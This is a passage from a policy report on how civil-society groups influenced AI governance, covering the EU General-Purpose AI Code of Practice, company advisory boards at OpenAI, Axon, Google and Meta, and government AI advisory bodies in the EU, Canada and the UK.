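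*European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports later talk of removing the requirement for outside evaluation, but the requirement survived. Under the final text, a provider can still skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already judged acceptable, or if a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluators.

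Safety and rights groups both wanted this rule, so they may have influenced it. But the drafters may have wanted it anyway, since Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, shared the safety groups' worries. If the drafters already agreed, the groups' comments may mainly have helped them resist the companies.

#### Abuse images

The consultation may have had its most direct effect on CSAM and NCII. In November 2024, the drafters surveyed participants on the first draft and asked how the list of risks should treat CSAM and NCII. The second draft put both on its secondary list. But the drafters must already have been considering the subject to ask about it, and they limited each answer to 500 characters.

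### Which groups did best?

AI safety groups had the easiest time with the list of risks. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control were on the main list in the first, second and final versions. The joint letter complains that the March framework still included loss of control but no longer included fundamental rights. Leading companies already addressed many extreme risks in their own frameworks, so a duty to assess those risks required less change than a duty to assess discrimination.

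They also had losses. The third draft would have committed companies not to retaliate against workers who told regulators about systemic risks. The final text has no separate commitment like this, and Torchio and Goodger count the removal of whistleblower protection among its most notable changes. The drafters instead asked the Commission to set up a reporting channel for whistleblowers. Torchio and Goodger also regret that the Code does little about the risks of models that companies use internally before release.

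Creators' organisations probably did worst. They could comment on the Code, but their main demand, the title-by-title list that the European Writers' Council wanted, was outside the discussion from early on. The first survey stated that it did not cover the Act's rule on summaries of training data, for which the AI Office was preparing a separate template. The second draft then said that checking datasets for copyright problems did not require a "work-by-work assessment".

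They also lost ground on the measures open for discussion. The first draft's measure on documenting data sources and authorisations is not among the second draft's eleven copyright measures. The second draft did ask providers to check datasets they had acquired from others, but Torchio and Goodger find that the final rules on lawful access and opt-outs essentially cover only web crawling, the automated copying of websites. They leave out other sources of training data, such as what users post on a company's own platform.

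Creators did keep some protections. Providers must not bypass paywalls or crawl piracy sites, according to Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. WITNESS notes that rightsholders get a way to complain. Torchio and Goodger also credit the Code with making providers show that they respect copyright, whereas creators traditionally had to prove infringement. They still expect little change in how large companies collect data.

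Disagreement among creators weakened their position. The Code relies heavily on robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone, and many rightsholders think it gives them too few options. But *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a European Parliament research briefing (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), notes that they had not agreed on a replacement and that at least six other standards were available. A sympathetic drafter therefore had no single alternative to adopt. This fits Gamson's finding that groups do better with a single demand and no internal factions.

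### Who endorsed the result, and who used the participants' names?

WITNESS called the final Code "a welcome and more balanced version" of the interests at stake than earlier drafts. It praised the broader approach to systemic risk, but remained concerned that private-sector interests had come before civil society's requests for stronger rights protections. Its view of outside evaluation is hard to follow, because it welcomes mandatory third-party audits but also regrets the lack of a more robust third-party requirement.

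Creators' organisations rejected the result. Torchio and Goodger report that rightsholders and other civil-society groups thought it contained significant compromises and left providers too much freedom to decide how to comply. But Marcelin and Apraxine found that rightsholders, like the rest of civil society, acknowledged some improvements. WITNESS and the creators may have reacted differently because rights groups had won something back since March, while creators had gained little comparable.

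The companies were divided as well. Some providers complained that the Code went beyond the AI Act, while other large technology companies welcomed the changes.

Officials and drafters used participation to defend the text. The second and third drafts both describe themselves as the result of "a collaborative effort involving hundreds of participants", and the statement published with the final safety chapter mentions feedback from civil society. The third draft records 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The Commission reported nearly 1,400 participants in the first round, according to Marcelin and Apraxine. None of these figures shows how many participants asked for something that the drafters refused.

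Some evidence suggests that this helped the Commission. Torchio and Goodger conclude that the Commission "for the most part, skilfully managed" an inclusive process and call the Code an acceptable compromise, although they also find that industry won significant concessions and that transparency declined towards the end. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large AI companies, is pleased that the drafters incorporated feedback. It may simply have liked the result, since it also welcomes the wider range of risks and the outside evaluations.

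The groups knew that the Commission could use their names in this way. They warned in the joint letter that the Code "could legitimise a technology landscape" in which companies decided for themselves whether to protect rights and children. Reporters Without Borders walked out the following month. Those who stayed criticised the drafts publicly and got part of the discrimination clause restored, so it would be wrong to call the rights groups co-opted. The creators' experience was closer to tokenism, because they had a visible place in a process that could not grant their main demand.

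### Who signed, and what happens next?

Most leading Western providers signed the code. The list the European Commission (2025) published in August includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories received a year's grace for models released after 2 August 2025, and the AI Office said it would be more lenient towards them when considering proceedings and fines.

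The Act's duties for new general-purpose models applied from that date. But the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have another year to comply.

Outsiders will struggle to see whether the discrimination clause makes any difference. The best evidence would be in the Model Reports, which should show how a company identified its systemic risks. The AI Office receives those reports, but the public gets at most a summary. Because the groups lost the argument over publication, they don't have the easiest way to check what their partial win on discrimination achieved.

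They will have a chance to reopen these questions when the AI Office reviews the Code, which Torchio and Goodger say must happen by 2027. The two want the Office to add discrimination to the list of risks, restore the whistleblower protections and extend the copyright rules beyond web crawling. They also want the Commission to set official rules for drafting such codes, with fairer representation of the different interests.

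WITNESS wants the AI Office to update the three chapters separately, which could help a small organisation follow copyright without also covering safety. The chairs of the safety chapter recommend a review about every two years, with advice from stakeholders but not necessarily in as much depth as the first time. A shorter review would take less of a group's time, but it could also leave less time to fight a bad draft. In 2025 the groups needed the months between March and July to recover even part of the discrimination clause.

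## What happens when AI companies put outside critics on advisory boards?

A company that sets up an advisory board also writes its rules, so advisers have only the rights the company chooses to give them. People who commented on the Code at least had a process backed by law and a published draft to argue about. Seats on a company's board are still valuable, because advisers may see a product long before the public does.

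### How companies build these boards

OpenAI's council on mental health and well-being is loosely structured. According to *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company assembled the members itself and consults them through check-ins and recurring meetings. The announcement doesn't mention pay, terms of office or dismissal, and it contains no promise to show the council a product before launch, to publish its advice or to respond to it. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company writes. It had said much the same a month earlier in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).

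There is a good case for leaving the final decision with the company, because if ChatGPT harms someone, the family will sue OpenAI and not a psychology professor who advised it. The company can still promise to publish the advice it rejects.

Axon, which makes Tasers and is the main supplier of body cameras to American police, gave its advisers more independence. In 2018 it set up an AI Ethics Board with experts in computer science, privacy, law enforcement and civil liberties. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the meetings, did research and drafted the reports, according to its *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*. The board could therefore write and publish its conclusions without relying on Axon's staff. After most of the board's members resigned in 2022, Axon replaced it with a council in a weaker position.

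| | OpenAI's council (from 2025) | Axon's AI Ethics Board (2018 to 2022) | Axon's replacement council (from 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | OpenAI convenes it | An outside chair, with staff from a university centre | An Axon executive vice president |
| What it sees | Topics that come up in regular meetings | Products on which Axon had agreed to consult it | A limited number of early-stage products each year |
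| Who tells the public | OpenAI says it will share what comes out of the work | The board, in its own reports | Axon, in yearly reports |
| Must the company follow the advice? | No | No | No |

### OpenAI and the erotic chat mode

OpenAI introduced its council on 14 October 2025 with eight members, mostly researchers and clinicians. By June 2026 the announcement listed only six, without explaining the change. Four are researchers at universities or a children's hospital, and a fifth, Robert Ross, is a former paediatrician who ran a health foundation. Only Mathilde Cerioli, of the non-profit everyone.AI, clearly works for a civil-society organisation. None of the six represents the families suing OpenAI over the deaths of ChatGPT users.

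The membership affects what co-optation could mean here, because a professor usually has no campaign to call off in the way a union can call off a picket. Besides their knowledge, these advisers could mainly offer OpenAI their good reputations.

Members of OpenAI's council had some influence from the start. OpenAI says it consulted several of them informally about parental controls before it announced the council. They helped decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their feedback "shaped the tone" of those messages. This is the company's own account, but it is specific and plausible. The influence it describes was over the design of a feature that OpenAI already wanted.

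Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. This was the advisers' first known test on a feature they opposed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says the post caught Altman's staff off guard. If so, the council probably had little chance to comment beforehand.

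OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent in unhealthy ways and that minors would find a way to access them. One member warned against creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. The company had reportedly already told them it would go ahead anyway.

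The worry about minors was well founded, because the software OpenAI planned to use to estimate users' ages at times mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that error rate would have let in about 12 million of them.

In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch without setting a new date, but said the feature was still coming. Later that month it shelved the plan, leaving it uncertain whether the feature would be released at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment.

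#### How much credit can the council claim?

The council's objection clearly wasn't enough on its own, since OpenAI heard it in January and carried on. The company then faced several other problems. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature suited the company's mission. OpenAI also had at least eight lawsuits against it over users' deaths and was dropping other consumer products, including its video generator Sora, to concentrate on its core business.

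Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests this may have been the decisive objection. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investor criticism and resistance inside the company were decisive. Both articles rely on the same *Financial Times* report and its anonymous sources, so they aren't independent findings.

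Still, the council may have made a difference in two ways. The research OpenAI promised covers emotional attachment, the council's first concern. The vote also seems to have become public after the postponement in early March but before OpenAI shelved the plan, so investors worried about OpenAI's reputation could read that its own well-being experts had all opposed the product. If that mattered, the council's influence depended on someone talking to a newspaper, because OpenAI had given it no right to publish.

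The council seems to deserve a modest share of the credit. It probably made it harder to go ahead, but the technical failures alone might well have kept the product off the market that spring.

The result isn't permanent either. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the erotic mode still had no launch date and that existing restrictions remained in place. OpenAI hasn't promised to consult the council again if it revives the idea, let alone get its agreement.

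#### How OpenAI used the council's name

On 27 February 2026, about a month after the unanimous objection, OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company wrote that it was "working closely with experts" from the council on a feature that would alert a trusted contact when an adult user might need support. The post also gave an update on the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, but didn't mention that the council had opposed the erotic mode.

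This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI was trying to gain legitimacy from the council. The feature may be useful and the credit may be accurate, but a reader worried about the lawsuits would have learned that experts were helping the company, not that they disagreed with it about a major product. Because the council had no publication of its own, OpenAI could choose which parts of the council's advice people heard about.

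The council is less visible in later announcements. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) refers only to "experts". The new rules bar ChatGPT from using romantic language with under-18s or encouraging emotional dependence. These rules match the council's concerns, but many child-safety groups would have asked for the same rules, so the match doesn't show that the council caused them.

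In October, OpenAI hosted a panel about teenagers in Washington, moderated by its chief global affairs officer. Cerioli appeared on it, and Kate Ruane of CDT, which had fought for the discrimination clause in the Code, was there too. Langreo (2026) reports in *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* that the panellists used the event to suggest ways to push the industry towards responsible products. OpenAI also gained from hosting respected outsiders.

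The council doesn't fit the definition of co-optation well. OpenAI used the council's name, but the members objected to the company's plan, and OpenAI eventually dropped it, at least for now.

### Axon and the Taser drone

The Axon board has a much longer record, and its members believed they had changed several of the company's decisions. The most important was about face recognition. In 2019, after a year of work, the board concluded that the technology was not yet reliable enough for body cameras and performed unequally across races and genders. Axon agreed not to develop it for that use, according to Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

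The board had a strong claim to credit for this decision, since it published its reasons and the company publicly accepted them. But it wasn't the only source of pressure. In April 2018, a coalition of civil rights groups had written to the board to raise "serious concerns" about the direction of Axon's products, in a letter posted online by EFF (2018), a digital-rights organisation. Axon also gave up less than it might seem, because a product that doesn't work yet is easier to forgo. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, cited technological limitations as well as ethics when he accepted the advice.

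A smaller decision may be better evidence of the board's influence. Axon had built a feature for collecting evidence from social media and web pages. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos, over-policing and the safety of people who submit evidence of police misconduct. Axon then disconnected the feature, according to Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. Obscure tools rarely attract public campaigns, so the board's concerns are the most likely reason for the decision.

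In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members also credited themselves with getting Axon to support legislation on licence plate readers and to create a group of community leaders who commented on its products. People who have given years to a board have a reason to believe it achieved something, but these members were leaving and had no reason to flatter the company.

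#### The vote and the announcement

In Project ION, Axon asked its advisory board to consider a narrow pilot of a Taser-armed drone, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board spent more than a year on the proposal. Members worried that such drones might lead police to use force more often, and a literature review they commissioned found mixed evidence about whether Tasers do that. The Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways* explains that members considered the safeguards Axon offered, but most thought deeper problems in policing still counted against the pilot.

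In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against Axon's pilot. It also listed the controls Axon would need if it went ahead anyway, and began work on a public report.

A gunman then killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Less than ten days later, on 2 June, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places. Surveillance cameras and AI would help activate the drones. The board had never considered this use, and it had warned for years against constant live surveillance. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that the company's operating principles required it to consult the board first. Friedman had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

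Police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour before killing the gunman, and Smith wanted a public conversation about a device that might stop an attacker without a gun. But Axon didn't expect to have a working device for years, so a few weeks of consultation would hardly have delayed it.

Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so unless the membership had changed since the vote, at least one person who supported it also resigned. This suggests that the broken consultation promise mattered to members separately from the drone. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before.

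On the same day, Axon said it was pausing the project. The resignations probably contributed, but Axon had already faced four days of public criticism. The board had publicly rebuked the plan, and EFF had urged people to question Smith during an open Reddit session. Smith said the discussion had given Axon a "deeper appreciation" of the issues, and regretted that members had left before the company could answer their technical questions, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

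#### What Axon did afterwards

Axon remained interested in armed robots after the pause. In April 2023, the company wrote that it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can emit a noise as loud as a rifle shot to distract people. Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had no product for sale.

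The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes alternatives to violence, proposed that investors vote to end the project and complained that Axon had bypassed its own advisers. Axon replied that a drone could probably have replaced lethal force in 57 percent of fatal police shootings, but it didn't share the analysis behind that figure when reporters asked about it. An ethics board with access to the company might have been able to check it.

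Axon had by then created its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders. The council gives its views on a limited number of early products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. In 2023, The Markup found no public reports from the council. The old board's reports had also disappeared from Axon's website, and the board's former web address led to Smith's letter about the pause. The Policing Project still hosts copies of the reports, which is a practical advantage of having an outside body write them.

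Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its body cameras that scanned for about 7,000 people on two watch lists. About 50 officers took part. They didn't learn of any matches during the trial because staff analysed the results later at the station. Smith called it "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate.

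The pilot doesn't necessarily break a promise, because the old board had said that face recognition was not yet reliable enough, and better technology could have changed its view. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that a pilot was a good idea in principle but that Axon should publish its evaluations and let local lawmakers debate the matter first. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. The board had delayed the technology by six years, but when Axon decided to go ahead, no outside body had a clear right to see its test results first.

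Drones have meanwhile become a large part of Axon's business. In November 2026, it agreed to a $1.2 billion deal that makes it the only seller of Skydio's drones to American and Canadian police (Roebuck, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones*, 2026). Police send these drones ahead to emergencies. They are a different product from the one the board voted on, but if Axon returns to arming drones, it will already have police departments as drone customers.

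### Google's council and the Partnership on AI

In March 2019, Google named an eight-member outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technology, then dissolved it little more than a week later, before it had met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member had declined the seat. Google had presumably wanted political variety, but its staff didn't accept that it could choose the critics by itself.

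Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded a broader body, the Partnership on AI, in 2016. It brings companies together with academics and civil-society groups to write guidance on responsible AI. A group that joins hopes to change how the whole industry behaves through regular contact, rather than advising one company about one product.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, writing that it saw an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" there. It supported dialogue in principle but had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

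This complaint is harder to answer than one about who gets a seat, because it is about results. The Partnership could fairly say that it never had the power to make its members do anything, and that shared guidance can still help people inside companies who want to behave better. But Access Now also had to justify to itself the staff time it spent. If a company attends the meetings, learns what rights groups want and then carries on as before, the meetings mainly help the company.

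The Partnership on AI has since set up an expert council. The Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, says the council will help keep its guidance independent and of high quality. The first members include academics from several countries and an employee of OpenAI. The council may improve the guidance, but Access Now's complaint was that companies didn't change in response to what civil society told them, and they could fail to act on better guidance too.

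### What people inside the companies say

Most of the evidence so far comes from advisers or from companies' public statements. To get an inside view, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 12 industry practitioners and subject experts about how commercial AI labs involve the public in their work (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, *Going Public*, 2023).

The interviewees generally believed in participation and thought it could make AI more beneficial. But it was expensive, the people trying to do it were scattered across their companies, and they worried about exploiting participants. Companies also had no incentive to be open about what they had done, so teams elsewhere couldn't easily learn from it. It was also hard to know whom to invite when a model could be used for almost anything. A lab that trains a general-purpose model has no obvious group to consult, unlike a hospital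 that buys a scheduling tool and can ask its nurses and patients.

The labs' piecemeal approach gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. This is close to what Birhane and colleagues call participation-washing, but the cause is different from the cynicism companies are usually accused of. A sincere employee with a small budget can run a good workshop, write up what people said, and find that the team building the product has no reason to read it.

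Twelve interviews can't establish how common this is, and the labs have grown enormously since 2023. People who agree to talk about participation are also likely to favour it. The study is more useful for explaining how participation can fail even when the staff want it to succeed. It also gives anyone offered a seat a reason to ask whether the person inviting them has any authority over the product.

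### Is public challenge better than consultation?

Several people connected with the Axon board came to doubt that such boards are the right place to settle these questions. Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who worked with it, found it "very problematic" that society relies on companies to set up boards that deal with their own products' harms. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from it, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop", because a company can override ethics when money is at stake.

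Political theorists call a decision contestable if the people it affects can find out about it, object in public, and take their objection to someone with the authority to change it. Orderly consultation gives a company much more control, because the company chooses the advisers, the question and the date.

The Axon case shows why it matters who decides what an advisory board reviews. The board spent more than a year on a narrow police pilot, and the company then announced drones in schools. Advisers can assess only the plan they are shown, whereas public critics can respond to what the company actually does. OpenAI's council had a similar problem with timing, since its briefing came three months after Altman had publicly announced the product.

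Private objections are also easy to ignore. OpenAI lost nothing by continuing with its plans after the council objected unanimously in January. The people who could hold it accountable were investors, regulators, plaintiffs and customers, most of whom can act only on what they know.

But outsiders who challenge companies publicly usually lack early information. The Axon members valued seeing what companies were "thinking about producing in the future", which protest could not have shown them, and they used that knowledge to inform lawmakers and campaigners.

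Public attention is also selective. Armed drones in schools and erotic chatbots make better news stories than a tool for saving web pages as evidence. The board got that tool disconnected without a scandal, and it would probably have stayed if Axon had relied on public anger to find its mistakes.

Public anger fades as well. Axon paused the Taser drone within days of announcing it but was writing about armed robots again less than a year later. A challenge needs some legal authority behind it to last, such as the authority Oakland's surveillance law provides. The former Axon board members moved in this direction in a January 2023 report, recommending that no police force use Taser drones without approval from local lawmakers and that a human always make the decision to fire.

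Consultation works reasonably well when a company is willing to build a product differently, but badly when the advisers think it shouldn't build the product at all. In that case, the most useful thing advisers can do may be to tell people outside the company what they have seen, if the terms of their role allow it.

### Do any companies give outsiders more power?

Axon's current council has become more visible. The company has published a yearly report since 2023, an improvement on what reporters found that September. But Axon describes the 2024 edition as a review of how its own Community Impact Team and the council are "advancing the future of public safety". Readers therefore get Axon's account of the council's work. They would need to see the advice itself, including what Axon turned down, to judge the council's influence.

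The best-known company board with binding power is Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out its ruling on an individual post unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but doesn't have to adopt. The board publishes its own decisions. Meta funds it through a trust, so the company can't simply cut off its money after a ruling it dislikes.

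These terms answer most of the complaints from critics of Axon and OpenAI. Anyone can see what the board advised and how Meta responded. The board has also dealt with AI, including in a 2024 ruling on fake nude images of two famous women.

The authority of Meta's Oversight Board doesn't cover the decisions that matter most to AI campaigners. The board can order Meta to take down a fake image, but it has no say over whether Meta releases a model that could be used to make another. Meta has also been willing to bypass the board. In January 2025, the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. In April, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure.

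## What happens when governments put civil society on AI advisory bodies?

A government usually appoints the members of its AI advisory body, sets the subject, and decides in private what to do with the advice. Few governments accept a duty to respond to the advice in public, as Meta must do with its Oversight Board's policy recommendations. But a government can also turn advice into law, so a seat on a weak body may matter more than the body's formal powers suggest.

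### The EU's expert group and its missing red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and recommend policy. Companies and business associations, including Google, IBM, SAP and Airbus, held nearly half the seats. Civil-society organisations, including the consumer federation BEUC, the trade union confederation ETUC and Access Now, held about seven. Most of the other members were academics.

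One of those academics, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, described the work in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, gently asked them to drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry members, and others who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on removing the words "red lines", and the published guidelines list "critical concerns" instead.

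Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", arguing that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay binding law. He also complained that only four of the 52 members were ethicists, but still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject.

This is one member's account, written by someone who had lost the argument, but it fits the documents well. In their December 2018 draft, the experts admitted they had not agreed on how far these uses raised concerns, and the final text contains no prohibitions. The motive for leaving them out is harder to establish, since a member could sincerely believe that bans belong in legislation rather than voluntary guidelines. The group also did not split neatly between companies and everyone else, because Bergmann worked for a company too.

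The prediction that ethics would delay law looks weaker now. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said the minimum requirements for high-risk systems derived from the group's guidelines, and the final Act's preamble lists the guidelines' seven principles. The group's influence on legislation is therefore easier to trace than that of most advisory bodies.

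EU lawmakers adopted only some of the red lines. They banned social scoring by both companies and public authorities. The Act excludes military AI, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons. Lawmakers did not ban systems that people can't understand, but they required human oversight of high-risk systems.

The group influenced the Act, but that doesn't show that its civil-society members did. Rights organisations were also campaigning for bans from outside the group. *Civil Society and AI*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes a joint statement by 119 organisations in November 2021 on fundamental rights in the Act. Social scoring was also an easy target for a ban, because most Europeans associated it with China and few European companies had much to lose.

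HIIG found a similar pattern in Germany's national AI strategy. The 2018 version barely addressed civil society's concerns. The government consulted more organisations for the 2020 update, which covered the environment and the effects of automation on workers. But ministries negotiated the measures with funding in private, and one participant concluded that civil society's concerns appeared "mainly" in the headlines.

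### Canada's new council

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026. It advises on the national AI strategy, which aims to speed up adoption, build "national champions" and make AI safer. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) names thirteen members. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (BetaKit, 2026) gives their affiliations, which allow a rough count by sector.

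Six members come from business, finance or consulting, including a co-founder of the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, a co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare and an adviser to McKinsey. Four come from AI research, and three are current or former public officials. Some fit two categories, such as Sanja Fidler, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who has also started an AI company.

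No member of the council represents a union, a rights organisation or an Indigenous body. One member, Yoshua Bengio, runs LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, so whether civil society has a seat depends on how the term is defined. Another member, Gillian Hadfield, studies AI alignment and governance. A group worried about extreme risks might therefore think the council well chosen, but a disability organisation would find no obvious contact on it.

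Canada's previous advisory body had a somewhat broader membership. The task force that advised on the strategy in 2025 included the Canadian Union of Public Employees and the First Nations Technology Council, according to Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*. A coalition of social-sector leaders still called it "industry-dominated" and wanted a separate council for civil society and communities, and some groups boycotted the accompanying consultation and ran their own. The union and the First Nations body did not move on to the new council, but two other task-force members did: Ajay Agrawal, who co-founded an investment firm, and Patrick Pichette, a former venture capitalist who now heads a government agency.

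In AI by All's open letter that month, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, the signatories accept that the council's members know how to run organisations, raise money and manage technological change. But they say the council lacks knowledge of social policy, mental health, environmental harm and the ways inequality becomes entrenched. They first ask for Indigenous participation "on a Nation-to-Nation basis", through a distinct process designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments and organisations. They also want representation for labour, disability communities, young people, human rights organisations and several other groups, and a permanent role so that the government doesn't consult them only after it has shaped the main decisions.

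The request for a separate Indigenous process is probably the stronger of the two, because it rests on constitutional rights and doesn't depend on winning a vote among business leaders. Seats for everyone else on the list might nearly double the council's size, but they would bring little power under its current terms. Ministers and departments remain responsible for policy, and the mandate as announced doesn't require them to respond to the council's advice. Carney will also "play an active role" in setting the agenda, according to *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (Canadian Press, in BNN Bloomberg, 2026). His role gives members rare access to the person who decides, but it also means they may not get to raise the subject they came for.

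Canada also has at least four AI advisory councils to choose from, according to The Canadian Press. The industry department, ISED, says the new council will complement its general AI council from 2019 and its advisory group on AI safety. Another council, for culture, has 14 members (Nichols, 2026, *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture*). Specialised bodies can give better advice than one large one, but they also let a government consult whichever is likely to give the most convenient answer, although nobody has shown that Canada does this.

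### Who gets heard in the United Kingdom?

In June 2026, the UK government set up a body with a much narrower task. The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which will run for an initial year, will help to create a profession of AI assurers, who check whether AI systems are safe and work as intended. The government's 2025 plan was for it to bring together "professional bodies, civil society and industry", according to BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, also from BCS, the computing institute that leads the work, lists eight founding members. Three are national bodies for standards, accreditation and measurement, two are professional institutes (including BCS), and two are individual experts. The eighth, the Ada Lovelace Institute, is the only civil society organisation among them.

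AI companies have none, but they have a separate advisory group under techUK, the technology industry's trade association. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) argues that industry's insight has to be part of every workstream. The consortium also has some observers, but the founding announcement describes no equivalent group for people the audited systems assess, such as job applicants or benefit claimants. Sue Daley, techUK's director of technology and innovation, heads the advisory group and is also a member of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants*.

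The Ada Lovelace Institute published the Bletchley dissenters' statement, which called for a law requiring independent testing. The consortium will produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an account of the information that assurers need. An Ada researcher welcomed its launch and promised to help advance its work. This support isn't co-optation, because the institute's research had already backed a professional assurance sector, and a testing law would need qualified testers. The institute's involvement would start to look like co-optation if it stopped asking for the law.

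Its best opportunity may be the work on access to information. An assurer can't say much about a system if the owner withholds the test results, and BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists identifying such barriers as one of the consortium's tasks. If the final guidance tells companies to disclose more than techUK's members would like, someone in the core group will have successfully argued for it.

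#### Growth Zones

Formal bodies are only a small part of how governments take advice. For AI Growth Zones, the areas the UK government has picked for large data centres, the main route to influence was through meetings. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (October 2026) examined who got meetings between July 2024 and June 2026.

- Businesses and trade associations accounted for 84 percent of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres.
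- Ministers met two community groups, both after the government had decided to put a zone in their area.
- Neither ministers nor the two most senior ranks of civil servants met any environmental organisation.

Campaigners say that UK ministers and senior officials met 137 businesses, some of them several times, and no environmental groups. They based this on 40 freedom of information requests to 18 government agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage.

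A government that wants data centres has to talk to the companies that build them, so a high business share is not damning by itself. The figures also leave out junior officials, who do much of the detailed work and may have spoken to environmental groups. The government says it welcomes those groups' views and has repeatedly claimed to have engaged with them, but *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (Smoke, 2026) found no evidence that it had. The article was published by Novara Media, a left-wing outlet, but evidence of a single dated meeting would refute its finding.

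The one formal body that might have helped, the government's Sustainability Working Group, was set up in January 2025 and includes no environmental groups. Spotlight on Corruption found that it met once in 17 months, so an environmental organisation that had secured a place could have attended only one meeting in that time.

Some decisions also came before there was anything to consult a group about. EuropeanPowell (2026), who advised on the Spotlight research, writes in *Zoned by the Applicants* that ten large data centres in the North East of England had planning permission six months before the government announced a zone there. The zone added no further data centres, so residents who wanted to stop one needed to be at the planning hearing.

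Spotlight on Corruption contrasts this with Germany, Canada and Ireland, where it says public consultations on data centres led to stronger environmental requirements. The consultations may have caused this, or governments already concerned about water and emissions may have been more willing to consult. Competition for ministers' time is also growing. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) uses a 2022 baseline of 42 AI-related lobbying contacts with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament.

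### European seats that are open on paper

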